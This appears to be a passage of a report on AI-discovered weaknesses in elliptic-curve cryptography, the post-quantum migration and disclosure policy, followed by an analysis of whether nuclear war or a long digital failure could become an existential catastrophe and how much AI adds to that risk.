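The American timetable dates from before the December warnings. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order Donald Trump signed in June requires important systems to use post-quantum cryptography for agreeing on keys by 2030. The deadline for signatures is 2031, and agencies have until 2035 to finish the whole transition. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) instead says the order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030.

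*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's plan for its own standards. NIST will discourage the use of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030, whatever the key size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026), and will stop allowing them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

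These dates made sense when the main danger was a quantum computer that might be many years away. If a rich state could already attack some 256-bit curves, 2030 is late and 2035 is much too late. NIST (2026) now wants organisations to speed up, starting with their most important systems, and Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish a faster timetable. An existing rule requires new equipment for US national security systems to be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027. Google had set a target of 2029, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027.

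The replacement has gone furthest where a few companies control the software. Martin reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web, already uses ML-KEM. Browser makers and large websites could make that change without asking users to do anything. Messages sent this way should stay secret even if AI has broken 256-bit curves.

Signatures are much further behind. Ryan found that some systems had begun to sign software and certificates with ML-DSA, but that it was less common than ML-KEM because engineers had considered secrecy more urgent. That was reasonable while they were waiting for a quantum computer, because signatures could not be forged until one was built. An attack that works on ordinary computers would remove that reason to wait. Valsorda now treats signatures as urgent too, and points out that a system is safe only once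 it no longer trusts any vulnerable key. Adding a new signature scheme does not stop forgery if the system still accepts the old one, because a forger can use the old one.

Equipment in power stations and factories will probably be the last to get post-quantum protection, just as it is the last to get ordinary software fixes. A controller that checks updates with a signature scheme built permanently into a chip may need new hardware. The NSA warned that owners who buy equipment without post-quantum protection now could have to replace it at great expense.

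AI may break some encryption before engineers have replaced it everywhere, but it is unlikely to expose all encrypted data at once. Web traffic is already fairly well protected against suspected weaknesses. Devices that nobody can update and old recordings of encrypted traffic are the most exposed.

### Hybrids and cryptographic agility

One precaution is to combine two schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both to read a message. The most common hybrid joins ML-KEM to a 256-bit elliptic curve, which is useful because ML-KEM is fairly new and the curve may be weak.

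If each scheme has a 5% chance of failing in the next ten years, and the chances are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that both fail. AI makes independence less certain, because the same model might be good at attacking both. If there were a 2% chance that some AI system could break both schemes, the chance of both failing would be at least eight times as high. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, the common hybrid now depends almost entirely on ML-KEM. It is no weaker than ML-KEM alone, but it gives less protection if ML-KEM fails than its designers intended.

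The NSA had long preferred its own users to adopt post-quantum schemes alone, rather than in hybrids that combine them with older ones. It now tells those who need a hybrid how to set one up, which Valsorda takes as a sign of how hurried the agency is. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also supports hybrids, and strongly recommends that NIST standardise more schemes based on different designs, even if they are less efficient. If someone then broke structured lattices, engineers would have a tested alternative ready instead of starting another nine-year search.

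Alternative cryptographic schemes are useful only if people can switch to them. Cryptographic agility means building systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. Engineers first need to know where the scheme is used. Many large organisations do not know this, because the scheme is hidden in old programs and suppliers' products. Engineers also need a way to turn off the old scheme everywhere once the new one works.

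Cryptographic agility cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. It also adds complexity, and a system that supports several schemes may have a flaw that lets an attacker force it to use the weakest. Updates can also be attacked, because a device normally checks a signature to decide whether the software containing its new cryptography is genuine. If attackers can already forge that signature, they can send their own software first. Engineers therefore have to change the signatures on updates before a practical attack exists, or build a second signature scheme into the device from the start.

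A rushed migration could also take important systems offline. Soghoian compares it to the Y2K problem, except that programmers around the world had years to prepare old computers for the year 2000. Hurst expects most website owners to notice nothing when their certificates change, since their suppliers do the work. Organisations with old or unusual equipment will have a much harder time, and gain the most from testing each change before installing it everywhere.

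### What should the public know?

For a week the public learned about these discoveries mainly through hints. Mowshowitz traces the speculation to 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly holding back important cryptographic results. Rumours spread that AI had broken RSA, or was about to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people not to ignore the NSA's warning and to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, says that Prince then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines.

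The price of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), by 5 December a US official felt the need to say that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not have to hoard food.

Soghoian complains that the people who understood the findings had promised to keep them secret, and that NIST said little and named no algorithms. This left the NSA as the best source of technical information. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA because documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that it had inserted backdoors into hardware and standards. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and kept them for its own use. There is no public evidence that settles this. If the NSA did know, it let everyone else plan a slower migration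 than they needed.

There is a good argument for withholding the attacks themselves, since a published method would help every hostile intelligence service before most organisations could respond. The case for hiding which schemes are affected is weaker. The NSA's list and the browser makers' decisions have already pointed attackers towards 256-bit curves, while an engineer with a limited budget still does not know whether to replace elliptic curves before RSA. Officials could have named the affected schemes and roughly estimated the resources an attack needs without explaining how it works. If they feared this would help attackers too much, they could at least have issued one clear statement instead of two that seemed to disagree.

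The companies' statement of 5 December clarified much of the situation. But the reporter Derek Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has revealed whether the attacks only weaken the schemes or break them completely.

The US National Security Agency is considering sweeping limits on cryptography research by AI companies, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rules could require researchers to have security clearances and to show the agency their findings first. It also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work.

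Anthropic and OpenAI oppose limits on legitimate research because other countries also have capable AI laboratories. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing research at home would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The withdrawal of HAWK in July supports their case, since its designers knew to withdraw it only because someone had looked for a weakness and reported it. Companies would have little reason to search for such weaknesses if they could not tell the designers.

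Some secrecy is still compatible with this. Telling the government shortly before the public gives engineers time to prepare, if they are also told early. But if rival laboratories are only months behind, secrecy gives them only months. That is long enough to replace most website certificates, which expire quickly, but not the controllers in a power station.

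## Could such a war or breakdown become an existential catastrophe?

The Second World War killed about 75 million people, or 3% of everyone then alive, and the world's population was soon larger than before. A future war or a breakdown of computer systems would be an existential catastrophe only if the damage were permanent. Much of the disagreement about AI as an existential risk factor is over how likely permanent damage is.

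### How much soot would rise?

Whether burning cities would cause a nuclear winter depends on how high their soot rises. Rain soon washes out soot that stays low in the atmosphere, but soot that rises above the rain clouds can cool the climate for years.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two studies of the same hypothetical war, in which each side explodes 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs. Michael Mills and colleagues assumed in 2014 that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach a height of 9 to 13.5 kilometres. Their climate model predicted the coldest average temperatures in 1,000 years and the loss of 20% to 50% of the ozone over populated areas. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018) simulated the fires instead of assuming where the soot would go. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes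 of soot, but the vast majority never rose above weather systems. Significant effects on global temperature lasted no more than five years, and no simulation produced a nuclear winter.

Reisner and colleagues used the same climate model as the earlier researchers, and when they simulated 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, they got much the same cooling. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much soot the fires would send that high.

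Alan Robock and colleagues objected that the fire simulation used a suburb of Atlanta with too little fuel for a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single rising column. The simulation also assumed dry air, although moisture condensing in a smoke plume releases heat that can carry the smoke higher. It covered only 40 minutes, while the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.

Reisner's group then tried 72 times as much fuel. According to Hess, this produced only about six times as much soot, because the fire ran short of oxygen. The group added that it had probably overestimated soot by a factor of 10 to 100, because it assumed that all the burnt fuel became soot. It also expected the concrete buildings of Indian and Pakistani cities to collapse into rubble that burns poorly. However, large fires can lift smoke into the stratosphere, as Canadian forest fires did in 2017.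 Nobody knows whether a bombed modern city would burn in the same way.

The US Congress asked for an independent review, which a National Academies committee published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say which side was right. It found large uncertainties at every step, especially in how cities burn and how societies would respond. It also thought a country at war would be more likely to use about half its nuclear weapons than the full arsenal some earlier studies had assumed.

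Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in their conclusion, because a first strike makes less sense if the resulting winter would ruin the attacker too. Neither side's politics are evidence of how high soot rises, so it would help if both groups ran their fire models on the same real city and published the differences. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

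### Who would starve?

In 2022 a group of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would run out of food at different levels of soot. The table shows their estimates for a case in which international trade in food stops and people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. The world population in the model is 6.7 billion, the 2010 total for the countries studied.

| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Nuclear weapons used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
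|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. Three to four years after that last war, the world's crops would provide about 90% fewer calories. If Reisner's group is right about fires, the same wars would put much less soot into the upper atmosphere, and far fewer people would starve.

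The number of deaths also depends on what people do. In the middle row, there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, wasted none and fed people all the crops now fed to animals. Countries that had just fought a nuclear war would be unlikely to manage this, but even partial cooperation could save hundreds of millions of people. David Denkenberger and others have proposed preparing to grow foods that need less sunlight, such as seaweed. However, the estimates leave out radioactive fallout and the destruction of ports, roads and fertiliser factories.

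Even the worst case in the table leaves roughly a billion people alive. Australia and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, though they might have to cope with large numbers of refugees. In these models, a nuclear winter could be the worst disaster in history without coming close to killing everyone, so the existential risk depends mostly on what happens to the survivors.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

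In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction. Suppose a disaster killed 99.99% of humanity and left 800,000 people in 80 separate groups. If each group had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. Rodriguez concluded that the chance of extinction would exceed 1 in 5,000 only if survivors faced odds about this bad.

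As with missile submarines, this calculation works only if the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 1% chance that a single cause, such as an engineered disease, would reach and kill every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 1%, however many groups there were.

Survivors would also have to rebuild. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without ending European civilisation, and farming and cities arose independently in several parts of the world. Survivors of a modern collapse would have advantages the first farmers lacked, such as books, tools, scrap metal and high-yielding crops.

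However, the first industrial countries relied on coal that was easy to reach, and people have already burned much of it. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that using up the rest would make recovery harder. Historical recoveries are also weak evidence because the survivors usually had outside help. Hiroshima passed its prewar population in 1958, but it could draw on the rest of Japan.

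A recovery that takes 1,000 years still counts as a recovery, but the main danger of such a delay is that something else could go wrong in the meantime. Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in 1,000 over ten centuries. The risk would be higher for a small, poor population.

Humanity could also rebuild and end up under a permanent dictatorship. If one side won a world war completely, it might rule everyone. Past dictatorships have fallen because they lost wars, their leaders died and the successors changed course, or people could see that life was better elsewhere. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a world government would remove the foreign rivals, and that new technology might solve the problem of succession. AI surveillance could help such a government find its opponents.

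Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. A 2022 model of great-power war gave a much lower estimate. It put a 1% chance on such a war leading to worldwide totalitarian rule and a 1% chance on that rule then being permanent, or 1 in 10,000 overall. Neither figure is based on data, and Caplan's includes dictatorships that would eventually fall.

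### A long digital failure without a war

A worldwide failure of computers and electricity could also kill a great many people, but it would leave sunlight, farmland and most buildings intact. William Graham's estimate for the United States, the most pessimistic one described earlier, implies that about nine in ten people would die. If the same proportion died worldwide, about 800 million people would survive, slightly fewer than would survive the worst case for nuclear winter. About a billion people lived without electricity in 1800, although they had working animals and skills that few people have today.

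Such a failure would be hard to make permanent. Every region would have to fail and stay down, since any country that restored its power could help others. The attackers would also need electricity and working networks, so a completely successful attack would leave them unable to continue it. Broken transformers would still need repair or replacement, but engineers built the first power grids without computers and could do so again.

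The more plausible dangers are indirect. A government might blame a rival for the failure and start a war, or take emergency powers and keep them. The National Academies warn that after a nuclear attack, shocks can spread through supply chains, financial systems and communications. A large digital failure could spread in much the same way. A disease outbreak would be harder to contain if laboratories and hospitals had no power.

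Any probability for this is a guess. A digital failure might be more likely than a nuclear war, but humanity should have a better chance of recovering from it, because a large nuclear war would destroy much of the same infrastructure and might also darken the sky.

### Published probabilities

Ord estimated in 2020 that the existential risk from nuclear war was 1 in 1,000, but warned that the true risk could easily be three times higher or lower. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even that range surprisingly precise for such a question. It also asks whether Ord's estimate for unaligned AI, 1 in 10, already includes AI that destabilises nuclear strategy. If it does, adding AI's effect on nuclear war to Ord's total would count the same danger twice.

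The Forecasting Research Institute asked larger groups in two projects. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 12 nuclear experts and 88 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) answered questions about nuclear risk. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) later surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* The table gives the median answers.

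| Event caused by nuclear weapons | Year asked | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million deaths within five years, before 2045 | 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2022 | 8% | 4% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In 2024, 401 members of the American public gave a median of 10% for the first event.

Dividing the third row by the second gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought extinction would be after a nuclear war that killed 800 million people. The result is about 7% for the experts and 2% for the superforecasters, so both groups expected humanity to survive such a war.

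The survey answers are not entirely consistent. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. In 2024, a different group of superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2045. Differences this size between surveys may mean very little.

### Why experts and trained forecasters differ

Different theories of nuclear strategy don't seem to explain the gap. Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters how fragile deterrence is and whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation, and found no significant difference between their answers. The superforecasters also knew what experts thought, and were better than the experts at guessing the median expert's estimate of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

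The groups probably start from different evidence. Superforecasters usually begin with how often something has happened before, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Experts spend their careers studying how that could change. People who worry about nuclear war may also be more likely to become nuclear experts. In the 2024 survey, experts at advocacy organisations tended to give higher estimates and those with government ties lower ones, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

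Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions about the next one to six months, which may not prepare them to judge the next 75 years. They have also underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. Relying on past frequencies works badly when technology is changing quickly, and their low estimates of nuclear risk could have the same weakness.

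The experts' record is no easier to judge. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred. The chance of no attack was 80% if they were right about the risk and 98% if the true risk was only 2%, so the outcome is weak evidence about which estimate was better.

Individuals also disagree much more than the medians suggest. A quarter of the experts in 2024 put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 1% or less, and another quarter at 18.5% or more. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives a more extreme example from March 2022, when eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

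To find out why people disagree, the Carnegie Endowment had 36 experts and forecasters work through specific crises set in 2029. They differed over basic questions about how wars escalate, such as whether a country would put its nuclear forces on alert before or after another hundred people had died, and whether anyone could control a war once it had become nuclear. Averaging their estimates does not settle those questions.

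### How much does AI add?

The 2024 survey addressed AI's contribution indirectly. It described a policy under which five nuclear powers (America, Russia, China, Britain and France) would jointly assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and suspend the most dangerous uses. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. No expert thought it would raise the risk.

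By contrast, the median participant would not have changed their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. This is some evidence against the fear that AI will make nuclear war much more likely by finding hidden submarines, though the survey didn't cover a scenario in which a country's whole nuclear force became vulnerable.

The next table applies the risk-factor formula to published values. Nuclear war cannot cause extinction unless it happens, so the part of the formula for a world without war can be left out. The added risk is the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, times the chance that it leads to extinction, times the share of the risk that is due to AI. The high row uses the experts' figures, and the middle row uses the superforecasters'. The low row is the same as the middle row except for the chance of extinction, which is 1 in 5,000, from Rodriguez's work.

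| Values | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction if it happens | AI's share | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 0.02% | 7% | 0.00006 points |
| Middle | 4% | 1.9% | 7% | 0.005 points |
| High | 8% | 6.9% | 20% | 0.11 points |

The added risk ranges from about 1 in 1.8 million to 1 in 900. Almost all of this variation comes from the chance of extinction, which is more than 300 times higher in the last row than in the first. The chance of a nuclear catastrophe doubles, and AI's share nearly triples.

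AI's share is the weakest figure in the table. It is a guess based on one policy about one use of AI, taken from a survey that predates the models of 2026. The true share could be larger, because the policy would not cover hacking, targeting or rivalry over AI. It could also be negative if AI prevents more wars than it causes. The table also leaves out permanent collapse and dictatorship, which could be more likely than extinction.

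Ord's broader estimate gives a larger result. Ord put total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6, so the tenth due to great-power war is about 1.7 percentage points. If AI accounted for 7% to 20% of that, it would add 0.12 to 0.33 percentage points. Both Ord's estimate and AI's share of it are guesses, since the survey behind those percentages did not ask about great-power war in general.

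The 2022 model of great-power war gave a similar total of 1% to 2% before 2100, though its author knew Ord's figure and may have been influenced by it. More than 99% of the risk in the model comes from weapons not yet invented. If that is right, AI might increase the danger more by speeding up weapons research than by making a war with today's weapons more likely.

### After a war that humanity survives

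A war could leave most people alive and still make a later catastrophe more likely. Governments that had just fought each other would find it hard to agree on limits for biological research or advanced AI. Defeated countries might rearm in secret, and the winners might continue their wartime weapons programmes. The United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War, but most of the danger from them came afterwards, when it and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands more.

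Ord's total existential risk of 1 in 6 over a century is equivalent to about 0.18% a year. If a great-power war doubled that for ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points of existential risk, even if the fighting itself did no permanent damage. If AI raised the chance of such a war this century from 45% to 47%, as in an earlier example, AI would add about 0.04 points in this way, or about seven times the middle figure in the table above. The doubling is a guess, but the calculation shows that the aftermath of a war could add more existential risk than the war itself.

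War might instead frighten people into being more careful. Governments founded the United Nations in 1945 partly for this reason. In the 2024 survey, about 15% of participants said they would lower their estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe if a nuclear weapon went off by accident, because the shock might lead governments to act. But governments also founded the League of Nations to keep the peace after the First World War, and a worse war began only 20 years later.

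The 2022 model puts the chance of a second disaster after a war at about 1 in 10,000, partly because humanity has not come close to extinction in modern times. That record is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, which war does not make more common, but much less so about engineered diseases and advanced AI, which are new and which hostile governments would have more reason to develop in a hurry.
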